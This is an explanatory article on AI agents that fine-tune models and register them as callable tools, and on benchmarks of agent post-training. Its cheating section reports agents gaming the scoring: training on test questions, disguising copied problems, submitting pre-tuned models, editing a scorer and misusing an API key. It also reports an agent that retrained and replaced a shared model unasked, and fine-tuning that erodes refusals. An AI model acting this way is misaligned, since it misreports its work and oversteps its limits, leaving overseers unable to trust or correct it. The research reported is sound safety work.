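# AI agents that train models and register them as tools: monitoring, permissions and governance

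## What does it mean for an agent to build a model and register it as a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it take actions, such as running code or opening a file, and feeds the results back to it. Some agents now use this loop to prepare data, train a new model, test it and put it where other programs can reach it. If the agent also lists the new model in a shared catalogue, other agents can find it and use it without any information about how it was built.

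An agent that trains a model and registers it as a tool combines two older practices. Automated machine learning has long searched for good model settings with little human help, and since 2023 researchers have built agents that write small programs for their own later use. Training and registering a model leaves behind working software whose behaviour nobody explicitly specified.

### Agents, tools and registries

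A tool is a function that an agent can call by name. A language model only produces text, so it cannot run the function itself. The surrounding software puts descriptions of the available tools into the model's input. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and the software runs the function and returns the result as text. Engineers call this exchange a tool call.

Registering a tool means adding it to a registry, the shared catalogue where agents look for tools. Many registries follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, the agent's software sends a server a `tools/list` request to learn which tools the server offers, and a `tools/call` request to run one. The list can change while agents are running. In the message flow in Model Context Protocol (2025), the server notifies the agent's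 software of the change and the software fetches the list again, so agents can start using a new tool without being restarted. Under the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may also show different callers different tools, depending on the permissions they present.

Imagine a company whose agents answer customer email. The company is invented, and every number about it is illustrative. One of its agents has taken a small open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download and alter, and trained it further to sort emails into five folders. It has then registered the result for 200 other agents. In MCP's format the entry might look like this:

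```json
{
  "name": "sort_customer_email",
  "description": "Sorts one customer email into billing, delivery, refund, complaint or other. Use before drafting a reply.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "email_text": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["email_text"]
  }
}
```

An agent calls the tool by writing its name. The agent's model reads the description, which is ordinary prose, to decide whether the tool fits the job. The software can use the input schema to reject a call that lacks the email text. Nothing in the entry indicates that a trained model does the work or how often it is wrong.

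Some registries hold more detail, such as *tool_registry* from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, which gives each entry a category and an estimate of its latency, cost and energy use per call. It lists a calculator at one millisecond and a mathematics language model with 7 billion weights at two seconds. I would call the language model a model tool, meaning a tool that runs a trained model, whereas a code tool runs readable program code.

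"Register" can also mean only to record that a model exists. Block's *Agents (MCP)*, the documentation for an inventory program named model-ledger, describes a function that an agent uses to register a model and add later events to its history. This does not make the model callable, and a company can easily have one kind of registration without the other.

### Fine-tuning and the low-rank adapter

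Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, and training adjusts them. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In *EvoDS*, Yang, Ning and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with about 8 billion weights, to work as a data-science agent. People ran this training, not an agent. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first worked through practice problems, producing 36,000 records of its steps. The researchers then trained the small model to reproduce those steps, going through the records three times. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. A further stage rewarded the model for solving problems by trial and error. Its average score on four benchmarks was 0.199 before this training, 0.363 after the imitation stage and 0.424 at the end.

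Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so engineers often train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights fixed. The common form is the low-rank adapter. Take one weight matrix W inside the model, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, or about 16.8 million. The adapter consists of a matrix B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and a matrix A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapted model can use

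W + BA

wherever the original used W. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the number in W.

The 16 is the adapter's rank. For an input x, the model computes Wx + B(Ax), where A reduces x from 4,096 numbers to 16 and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The method therefore relies on the task needing a change simple enough to express through 16 numbers, which is plausible for sorting emails into five folders. A higher rank allows a more complex change but saves fewer parameters. At rank 2,048, the adapter would have as many parameters as W.

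A language model contains many such matrices. If the email agent adapts 200 of this size, its adapter has about 26 million weights and takes up roughly 50 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a base model with 8 billion weights. The adapter is useless without the exact base model it was trained on. The agent can also add BA into W once and save the sum. The merged file is structured like any other full model, and a person would need the original weights to work out what changed. In both cases, it helps to keep the model's lineage, which is the record of the base model, data, code and agent that produced it.

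### The pipeline, from a gap to a replacement

The work starts when a person or the agent notices the need for a new model. In the invented company, an agent sends every incoming email to a large general model to find out which folder it belongs in, which is slow and expensive. The only record of this step may be a task description or a few lines in the agent's log.

Next the agent gathers data. It finds 12,000 emails that staff have already filed, uses 10,000 for training and holds back 2,000 for the test. The artefacts are the dataset and the record of how the agent split it. *AUTOSURROGATE* (Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns this stage to a separate agent. The system trains neural networks to imitate slow simulations of underground carbon storage, and its Data Analysis Agent checks the files and writes a profile of the data for the agents that follow. The test case split 1,000 simulations into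 700 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test.

Fine-tuning produces a training script, the chosen settings, a log and one or more checkpoints (saved snapshots of the weights). The first attempt often fails. AutoSurrogate handles failures without human help. If training becomes numerically unstable, the training agent restarts with tighter limits, and if accuracy stays too low, it switches to another of eight network designs. When the retries run out, it uses the best checkpoint from the entire search. The language model makes the decisions, but fixed program code does the arithmetic, so an error in the model's text cannot directly corrupt a calculation.

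The agent then tests the model on data held back from training and records the score. If the email sorter gets 94% of the 2,000 held-back emails right, it has misfiled 120 of them. This step produces a test report, and the report's usefulness depends on who chose the test and whether the test data was in fact kept out of training.

Packaging turns a file of weights into something that runs on request. The agent writes a short wrapper program that accepts an email, passes it to the model and checks that the answer is one of the five folder names. It then puts the wrapper and weights on a server or in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Registration adds the entry shown above, with its name, description and schema. This takes a moment and makes the model available for others to use.

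Other agents now have to find the tool. A company with a dozen tools can show every agent the full list, but *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of scientific tools that had passed 2,700 by July 2026. Agents search it by keyword, by asking a language model, or by comparing the meaning of a request with the meaning of each description. The keyword search gives most weight to words in a tool's name. The wording of an entry therefore affects how often agents use the tool, regardless of the tool's quality. Calls are logged if someone has switched logging on, which is optional in ToolUniverse.

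Finally, customers start writing about a new product, the sorter's accuracy drops, and an agent trains a successor. Promotion means moving a registered version from testing into general use, or making it the default. A careful registry keeps both versions and a record of the switch. Hazy Research's code simply stores each entry under its name, so a second entry with the same name overwrites the first without warning. It also has aliases, such as `llm_small`, that stand for a particular model. Callers who use a fixed name may get no sign that the model behind it has changed.

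### Why a model tool is harder to inspect than a code tool

Suppose the agent had sorted emails with ordinary code that returns "billing" if the text contains "invoice". A colleague who doubts the rule can read it and work out what it will do with a new email. But such rules go out of date, which is a good reason to train a model instead. The University of Waikato's *Machine Learning Group* gives the example of an email filter, where fixed rules become outdated as spammers adapt.

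The trained sorter has no line of code for handling invoices. It computes its answer through billions of multiplications, and a reviewer who opens the adapter file finds 26 million numbers. The reviewer can read the wrapper code, but to learn about the model they must test it on chosen inputs or probe it, which means measuring its internal activity as it runs. Both methods give evidence only about the cases someone thought to try.

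In an example from Gao and colleagues, an agent used a model tool to predict whether a chemical compound, ML216, was likely to damage the liver, and got a risk score of 0.99. The model had no explicit rule the agent could check to explain the score, so the agent tested five close chemical relatives, which all scored between 0.987 and 0.992. The structure they share may be toxic, or the model may have learned to give that structure high scores for a bad reason. Gao and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis that needs laboratory data, which seems right because more calls to the same model could not settle the question.

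### Three very different things to build

The simplest model an agent can build is a small predictor, which takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a label. For example, it might estimate delivery times from distance and weight. It can be wrong, but only within a narrow range of outputs. AutoSurrogate's networks are much larger, but they belong in this category too because they return only predicted pressure and carbon dioxide levels.

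A specialised language model can return more varied output. The email sorter is one, and without its wrapper it could answer an email with any text. That text goes into the calling agent's input and can influence what the agent does next. ToolUniverse relies on a fine-tuned language model of about 1.5 billion weights, which turns requests and tool descriptions into lists of numbers so that the software can compare them. This model writes no text, but it affects which tools ToolUniverse shows the agents.

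An agent could also train a replacement for the model that runs it. "Tool" is a poor description of that replacement, because it would make all of the agent's later decisions, including what to train next, whereas other agents call the email sorter when they need it and can ignore its answer. The training of Qwen3-8B for EvoDS would be an example if the agent had started and run it. The boundary is blurry in practice, because an agent that delegates most of its thinking to a language model in the registry has already largely replaced the model that runs it.

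### TuiML: a library built for agents

*TuiML* (Verma, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine-learning library designed for agents. Older libraries are designed for programmers who have read the manual, and agents that use them from memory sometimes call functions that do not exist. In TuiML, every component has a machine-readable description, and the library checks each call before running it. According to Glama's *tuiml* page, the library offers agents 30 MCP tools and more than 300 components.

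The paper reproduces one session in full. A user asks the agent to find and tune the best classifier for iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species. The agent lists the 142 available classifiers, picks three and compares them by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, comes first with an accuracy of 0.967. The agent then tries four combinations of settings and reaches 0.973. It asks whether to serve the model, the user agrees, and the agent makes one more call to make the model available at an address on the same computer.

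The gain from tuning is one flower in 150, so the session shows that the steps work together but gives little evidence of the agent's skill. The published benchmarks have a similar limit. Across 51 datasets, TuiML's algorithms were about as accurate as those of two established libraries, but Verma and colleagues leave to future work a controlled comparison between agents that use TuiML and agents that write free-form code. They also describe the library as alpha (early-stage) software and warn that a call can pass every check and still set up a statistically unsuitable experiment.

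Serving and registering are separate functions in TuiML. Serving gives a fitted model, one that has already learned from data, a web address where programs can send it new cases. Registering adds a component, such as a new algorithm, to the library's catalogue. Because search and execution both use that catalogue, agents can find and call a new component immediately. Serving the iris model does not add it to the catalogue, and its address, 127.0.0.1, works only from the computer it runs on. For the company's 200 agents to call such a model by name, somebody would have to put it on a server they can reach and write a catalogue entry for it. TuiML also has a community hub for sharing algorithms, datasets and models, according to its summary on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

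### From agents that wrote code to agents that train models

The first tool-making agents produced short programs. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reviews three of them, CREATOR, LATM and CRAFT, from 2023 and 2024. All three wrote their tools from scratch and could not install software or work with files, which kept the tools simple. Wölflein and colleagues' own system, ToolMaker, starts from the published code of a research paper. It installs that code in a container, writes a function around it, then runs and repairs the function until it seems to work. It produced correct tools for 12 of 15 tasks, at an average cost of $0.94.

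Two of those 15 tasks asked for a tool that trains a model. ToolMaker built one of them, which trains a classifier on images of tissue samples, after nine rounds of repair. It failed to build the other, which was meant to train a model for medical scans. Even the successful tool is a function that trains classifiers when an agent calls it, rather than a trained model offered as a tool.

EvoDS also has its agents notice when they lack a suitable tool. A manager agent hands out subtasks to specialists in work such as cleaning data and building models. When none of a specialist's tools fits, it writes a new one, runs it and stores it if it works. The tool becomes a permanent part of that specialist's set once the system has generated it three times, with repeats recognised by name. The modelling specialist creates its tools with a function called `machine_learning_tool_creation`. In one case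 it was given a dataset in which one class was much rarer than the other, wrote a tool for such data, and used it again on a later task. Over the tests EvoDS made 279 tools and called them 925 times, with some gain in its scores. Each stored tool contains a name, a description and code, but not the weights that the code produces, so a reviewer can at least read the code that builds the model.

ToolUniverse, a tool registry, adds code tools and trained models in different ways. One of its modules writes new code tools from a plain description, and a human expert reviews each one before it enters the library. Trained models often need special hardware, so they stay on their owners' servers. To reach them, ToolUniverse registers the address of an MCP server and loads every tool that the server offers. A remote model then looks the same to the calling agent as a local function.

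| System | Who identifies the need | What the agent produces | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaker | A user | Functions built on research code, one of which trains classifiers | A container and a function |
| EvoDS | The agent | Code, including code that trains models | The agent's own tool set |
| ToolUniverse | A user or contributor | Code tools; trained models come from elsewhere | A shared library, after human review |
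| AutoSurrogate | A user | Trained neural networks | Checkpoints and a report |
| TuiML | A user, in the published session | Fitted and tuned predictors | A local address; registering components is separate |

None of these five, as described, takes an agent from a gap it noticed itself to a fine-tuned model that other agents can call. TuiML covers the largest part of that process, and EvoDS is the only one that starts the process itself. Joining the pieces looks like modest engineering. An agent with a trained model on a server needs a wrapper that supports MCP and permission to add the server's address to a registry, and ToolUniverse already supplies a function that does most of the wrapping.

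## How well do agents train models, and do they do it without being asked?

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents train models. In each run, an agent had ten hours with one H100, an Nvidia chip for training AI, to raise a small base model's score on a test. A base model has learned only to continue text and often fails to answer a question in the required form. Companies turn base models into assistants through post-training, which combines fine-tuning on example answers with trial-and-error training for rewards. The agents had to do a narrow version of this.

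### Ten hours, one chip and no starter code

The researchers paired each of four base models with each of seven tests, making 28 pairings. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The tests covered competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing (ArenaHard) and health advice (HealthBench). The leading agents, running in their makers' own software, attempted each pairing three times.

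The agents got no training data, starter code or suggested settings. They had internet access and a script that scored their current model on the target test whenever they ran it. The instructions forbade them to train on the test questions, alter the scoring script or fine-tune any model except the one supplied.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on the programming test. The untrained model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried first. The agent searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test's problems. It then started training on 203,178 examples, but the job hit a time limit after almost six hours with only 38% of the work done. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. The finished model would not load at first, which the agent traced to a missing configuration file, but it then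 scored 28.7% on 150 problems. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

The misjudged first job used more than half the time, but the agent recovered without help. Its language model calls cost $4.62, and renting the chip for ten hours costs up to about $30. At that price, a company could let an agent try this whenever it thinks a new model might help.

### Where the points come from

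Rank and colleagues combined the seven tests into one weighted score. The weight of test *i* is proportional to

1 / (official score on *i* − base score on *i*)

where the official score is that of the versions the models' own makers tuned, and the base score is that of the untrained models. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. A test on which the makers gained little therefore counts for more. AIME and GPQA together carry 45% of the total, and function calling carries 7.5%.

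In the March 2026 paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions tuned by their makers. The table also covers few-shot prompting, where the researchers left the model untrained, put a few solved examples into its input and dropped the chat formatting.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, few-shot | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Tuned by its makers |
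|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard (writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted score | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Few-shot prompting, which needs no training, scores 18.1%, while the best agent, Opus 4.6, scores 23.2%. The agent's entire lead came from function calling, which contributes about 5.7 points to its score (0.0746 × 75.9). Without that test, the agent's total is 17.5 and the few-shot total is 18.0. On the other six tests, the agents probably taught the models mostly to give answers in the right form. Rank and colleagues expected this to make the climb from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easy, and thought that approaching the official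 models would take harder methods.

Function calling is also where agents beat the developers' own tuned models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's tuned version scores 67%. An agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, while Hugging Face's release, which the company had trained for tool use, scores 84%. Rank and colleagues count a third win on GPQA, where the agent's Gemma-3-4B scored 33% and Google's scored 31%, but the difference is about nine questions out of 448 and could easily be due to chance.

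The comparison with Google favours the agent, as Rank and colleagues point out, because the agent had to do well on only one test, while Google was building a model for conversation, reasoning, many languages and safety. That difference may not matter to someone who wants a registered tool. The invented company's email sorter has one job, and the agents did best on narrow jobs with a clear score. However, fine-tuning for that job can also change unrelated behaviour.

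Reliability is a bigger problem for such a company. Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on function calling with a standard deviation of 17.8 points, and GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. Some of these runs produced excellent models and others produced almost nothing of use, so a good average is a poor guide to the quality of any one model an agent trains.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The abstract of *PostTrainBench* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the best agent's score as 27.9%. A secondary table dated 13 November 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 43.8%. However, version 1.2 of the benchmark uses a different set of tests, so the 43.8% isn't comparable with the older figures of 23.2% and 51.1%.

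### Familiar methods and early finishes

The agents were free to use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers. Only the Claude agents added a stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Otherwise, the agents changed the data and settings, rewriting their training scripts up to ten times in some cases. They differed more in their use of adapters. GPT-5.3 Codex almost always used a low-rank adapter, while Gemini 3.1 Pro adjusted all the weights in about two-thirds of cases.

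Many agents also stopped long before the ten hours were up. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours. When the researchers offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth, and the researchers dropped the experiment. Some weaker agents failed to produce a working model. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended without valid weights, and its overall score of 7.4% was no better than that of the unmodified models.

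The software used to run the agent's model also affected scores, though not for every model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents, and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Cheating, and how the researchers caught it

Some agents raised their scores by methods the researchers had ruled out, which is a form of reward hacking. To catch this, Rank and colleagues had another agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, check each run's code for training data that overlapped with the test and for use of a forbidden model. They told this judge to treat the data as disallowed if it could not determine whether there was overlap. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score.

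In the later rounds of testing, the judge flagged contaminated data 23 times across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs, eight of them on the programming test.

The flagged behaviour ranged from possible mistakes to something that looks like concealment. The public copy of the function-calling test stores its evaluation questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them as training data, possibly by mistake, as a hurried person might. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its data scripts. In one case it added a suffix to the function names but left the logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying.

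After several failed attempts at training Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the version that the model's makers had already tuned, and wrote in its script's notes that it had done so. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, Claude had also downloaded a tuned model instead of training the base model, and a Codex agent had edited the scoring software to inflate its results. Under the later rules, Claude once considered using the tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, but reread the instructions and went back to the base model.

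Another violation involved a key to OpenAI's paid models. The agents had the key because some tests use such a model to grade answers, and their instructions allowed them to use it only for that. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B for creative writing. After two and a half hours it noted that it must not use the key to generate training data. By the seventh hour its models were still producing garbled text, and it used the key to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once. If they are right, an agent can lose a rule during a long job when the rule exists only in its instructions. The judge's two questions did not cover the use of keys.

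*To Train or To Game*, an essay on the benchmark, blames the design. It argues that the easiest way to a higher score was often illegitimate, that penalties came only afterwards, and that from the agent's perspective there was no real difference between improving the model and gaming the test. The design did create the opportunity, but the instructions explicitly banned training on test data, and the agents regularly repeated the ban in their own notes. Agents also differed in whether they took the opportunity, since Gemini 3.1 Pro worked under the same rules and the judge never flagged it. A company would have similar conditions, because an agent that trains a tool for a registry will usually know which score people will use to decide whether to accept it.

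Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and cheating, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags for cheating. I find the evidence weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, only 1.6 points behind, with no flags, while Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3% and cheated on four tests. It is more plausible that stronger agents cheat in ways that are harder to notice, in which case the flags undercount their cheating. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss cases as well as raise false alarms.

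In the best-known result, GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 89% on function calling. The judge must have passed that run, or it would have received the untrained model's score. But the researchers found the same agent training on that same test with three of the four base models. The 89% may well be legitimate, but it deserves a closer look than a result from an agent with no record of cheating.

### What fixed procedures add

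An agent with only a command line can spoil a training run before it begins, for example by formatting the data in a way the model does not expect. Yu, Yin and colleagues (*AutoTrainess*, 2026) tried to prevent this by turning the way experienced engineers work into procedures and scripts for agents. The agent sets a goal for the next attempt, builds and checks the data, and does a small trial run before the full one, always using the same training program. It then scores the model, sorts the failures by likely cause and adds an entry to a log.

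Yu and colleagues tested this on PostTrainBench with the same ten-hour limit but on an H20, a less powerful chip than the H100. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 23.21% with a bare command line and 26.94% with the procedures. In OpenCode, its score rose from 19.71% to 23.35%. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, rising from 12.13% to 19.58%. The benefit was uneven, and GPT-5.4 in Codex scored a point lower with Gemma-3-4B when it had the procedures.

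These are single figures with no measure of spread. In Rank and colleagues' repeated runs, GPT-5.4's scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so luck could explain part of a 3.7-point gain. Luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern, since the score rose in all three comparisons.

Yu and colleagues also removed the procedures one at a time, using Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.4 in Codex. The score was 32.6% with everything in place and 26.7% with a bare command line and no procedures. It was 29.1% without the data procedure, 24.1% without logging and planning, 24.0% without the evaluation procedure, and 20.2% without the training procedure. Three of the four incomplete versions scored lower than the bare command line.

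The likely reason is that the steps depend on each other. The training procedure specifies where to save finished models and in what form, and without it the later steps often failed on ambiguous files. Without the evaluation procedure, the share of evaluation actions that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. Without a log, the agent lost track of which model to test and which earlier fixes had worked.

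Poor bookkeeping seems to hold agents back at least as much as a lack of machine-learning knowledge. Fixed steps and a written log, which companies have their own reasons to want, also produced better models in these tests. The agents still worked mostly by trial and error. With all the procedures in place, they trained and evaluated a model 111 times and kept an improvement seven times.

### One known test and a borrowed recipe

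A sceptic can object that these results measure very little, because the agents tune each model for one known test and follow recipes that people worked out earlier. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page says the combined score reflects "broad post-training competence". The 28 pairings do provide breadth, but each trained model had to do well on only one test.

PostTrainBench also let the agents score their models on the target test throughout the run, and the judge's rules allowed them to read the test questions as long as they did not train on them. Even an agent that follows these rules will get a somewhat inflated score if it tries eight versions and submits the best, because that version scored highest partly by luck on those particular questions.

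Researchers disagree about how much an agent may learn from the test. In Yu and colleagues' procedure, the agent sees 15 random test questions and their correct answers after each round, and uses what went wrong to plan the next attempt. A separate check screens the training data for leaked test items. Rank and colleagues counted something similar as contamination when Opus 4.6 went through its failures on the function-calling test one by one and generated data to target them. The first approach seems closer to diagnosing weaknesses and the second to training for the test, but it is hard to say where one becomes the other.

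*FT-Dojo* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem by using separate data for feedback and final scoring. Its 13 tasks cover mathematics, patent examination, chemistry, finance and table analysis. Agents chose and cleaned their own training examples from a shared pool of raw data, some of it poor. For the mathematics task, 82% of the examples lacked a worked solution. While they worked, the agents could submit models for scoring on a validation set and see which answers were wrong. At the end they submitted their best model, and the researchers scored it on a separate test set.

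The agents started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its makers had already tuned, so the agents could gain less just by teaching it to answer in the right format. Li and colleagues compared OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, with FT-Agent, a system they built for fine-tuning. FT-Agent tests each plan with quick checks and a very short training run before starting a full one. On one task it completed seven rounds in ten hours, while OpenHands was still in its first round when time ran out.

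On the held-out questions, FT-Agent had the best results in 10 of the 13 tasks. It raised the model's score for editing molecules from 22.2% to 53.3%, and its F1 score for judging whether a patent claim is new from 26.2 to 41.1 (F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right). It raised the data analysis score only from 32.8% to 34.5%. OpenHands lowered that score to 23.2%, but beat FT-Agent at predicting chemical reactions.

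Some of the test sets are tiny. FT-Agent's 13.3% in competition mathematics means two correct answers out of 15, where the original model had none. FT-Agent usually beat the fine-tuning that Li and colleagues list as manual, but the manual version was weak in places and scored zero at editing molecules. In finance, manual fine-tuning scored higher, with 71.7% to FT-Agent's 67.5%.

Still, the larger gains are reasonably good evidence against the first half of the objection, because a model that had only memorised its practice questions would not improve this much on questions that the agent never saw. The held-out sets don't test how the models would do on a different kind of question, or on tasks they were not trained for. The email sorter would face this problem when customers begin to write about a new product.

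The sceptic is right that the agents used standard methods, and that those in Yu and colleagues' tests improved when they received more human know-how. This is a good reason to doubt that PostTrainBench shows agents doing original research. It matters much less for a model built as a tool, because carefully applying a published method would be enough to train a model that sorts emails.

The newer *Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) makes borrowing harder by blocking internet access during its six tasks, so agents cannot fetch existing solutions. In one task, the agent has 12 hours and four GB300 chips to design and train a language model from scratch, choosing its size and structure. The human comparison is OLMo 2 1B, trained according to its published recipe. In another task, the agent trains Llama-3.2-1B to prepare it for a later stage of reinforcement learning that the agent cannot change.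 The score depends on how much the model gains in that stage, which should make it harder to tune directly for the final number. However, agents can still use recipes that their underlying models learned from internet text. They also cannot search for data online, which was a large part of the work in PostTrainBench.

### Training that nobody requested

The agents in these benchmarks trained models because someone told them to. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 paper from the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that did so on its own initiative. In the experiments, one copy of an open-weight model ran the coding agent, and another copy ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same file.

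The application turned plain requests, such as adding a column to a table, into commands in kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. The model had therefore had no chance to learn kelp, and the application got 0% of the held-out requests right. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly, without mentioning training, weights or deployment.

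The agent concluded that the translation bug came from the model it shared with the application, so it fine-tuned that model and replaced the old version. From then on, the application and every coding agent the system started later ran on the new weights.

The model couldn't handle kelp, and fine-tuning is a normal way to add missing knowledge. A human engineer might well have fine-tuned it too. But I would expect a careful engineer to ask before replacing a model that other services depend on, and the agent replaced it without asking.

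Irregular varied the conditions to see what made agents more likely to choose fine-tuning. More capable models chose it more often. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

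That last finding fits the benchmark results. To replace a model, an agent has to train one that works, and many PostTrainBench runs failed to do that. So a lack of skill currently prevents some replacements that agents would otherwise make. As agents get better at training models, they should complete more replacements, even if they become no more inclined to propose them.

Irregular's setup gave the agent everything it needed: the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the result. Many coding agents have none of these, and a company that rents a model over the internet does not hold the model's weights. The experiments show that an ordinary request can lead to retraining under favourable conditions, but they do not measure how often this happens in real companies. A pipeline in which agents build and register models would have to provide the same conditions deliberately.

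In one of two further demonstrations, the retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. Deleting the sensitive file afterwards would not have helped, because the information was already in the model's weights. In the other demonstration, retraining removed the model's trained refusal of a certain kind of request. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

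Unlike the agents that cheated on PostTrainBench, Irregular's agent broke no rules it had been given, because no one had told it whether the model was part of the system it should fix. Irregular argues that training and deploying a model can each be legitimate engineering even when nobody has authorised the agent to do both. It therefore recommends controls on whether an agent may change a model and on who approves the result.

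Suppose someone at the invented company asks an agent to stop the sorter misfiling refund requests. The agent could edit the wrapper or train a new adapter. If it keeps the adapter separate and loads it only for the sorter, the change affects the company's 200 agents (an illustrative number) only through the folders the sorter picks. If it merges the adapter into a base model that those agents also run on, it changes all of them, though only the sorter needed fixing.

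## What can be wrong with a model that an agent has trained?

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for everything it does. While the email adapter is loaded, the model computes (W + BA)x for every input x, whether the text is an email or a question about medicine. The adapter has no effect on an input only if Ax is zero, which means that x has no component along any of A's 16 rows. Training does not push towards that outcome, because it only reduces the loss, which here is the average error on the 10,000 training emails. An adjustment that improves the sorting therefore lowers the loss even if it damages something else the model does.

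The held-back test has the same gap, because its 2,000 emails come from the same collection. If two adapters sort all 2,000 the same way, they get the same score, even if one of them also makes the model give dangerous medical advice.

To see how far such changes reach, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data and compared their internal activity before and after, on both training prompts and unrelated ones. The shifts on the two sets of prompts overlapped moderately to strongly. They also tried different learning schedules, but no strong run learned the narrow task as well while behaving better elsewhere. Training on harmless data may have narrower effects, but it can cause side effects too.

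### Training on harmless data can weaken refusals

Companies that release language models usually train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even when the data is harmless. An agent that trains itself chooses the fine-tuning data, which people did in that study.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word misevolution for harmful change that arises from an agent's self-improvement. Besides agents' memory, tools and workflows, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves. Four came from Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. A Python interpreter checks the answers, and the model gets a reward for correct ones. They gave each model the same harmful requests before and after this training.

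| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals of malware requests | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested | 64.8% → 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested | 66.2% → 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% | 54.0% → 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% | 54.8% → 78.6% |

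Anyone who looked only at the mathematics column would promote all four models. The first model's drop on HarmBench amounts to 18 more unsafe answers out of 400, which could be partly chance. But all four models got worse on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the malware test's 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

Some of the decline in safe answers may be due to the model getting better at writing. When a weak model tries to write something harmful and fails, its answer can count as safe, and a more skilled model would fail less often. This doesn't explain the malware result, because that test counts an answer as safe only if it declines the request.

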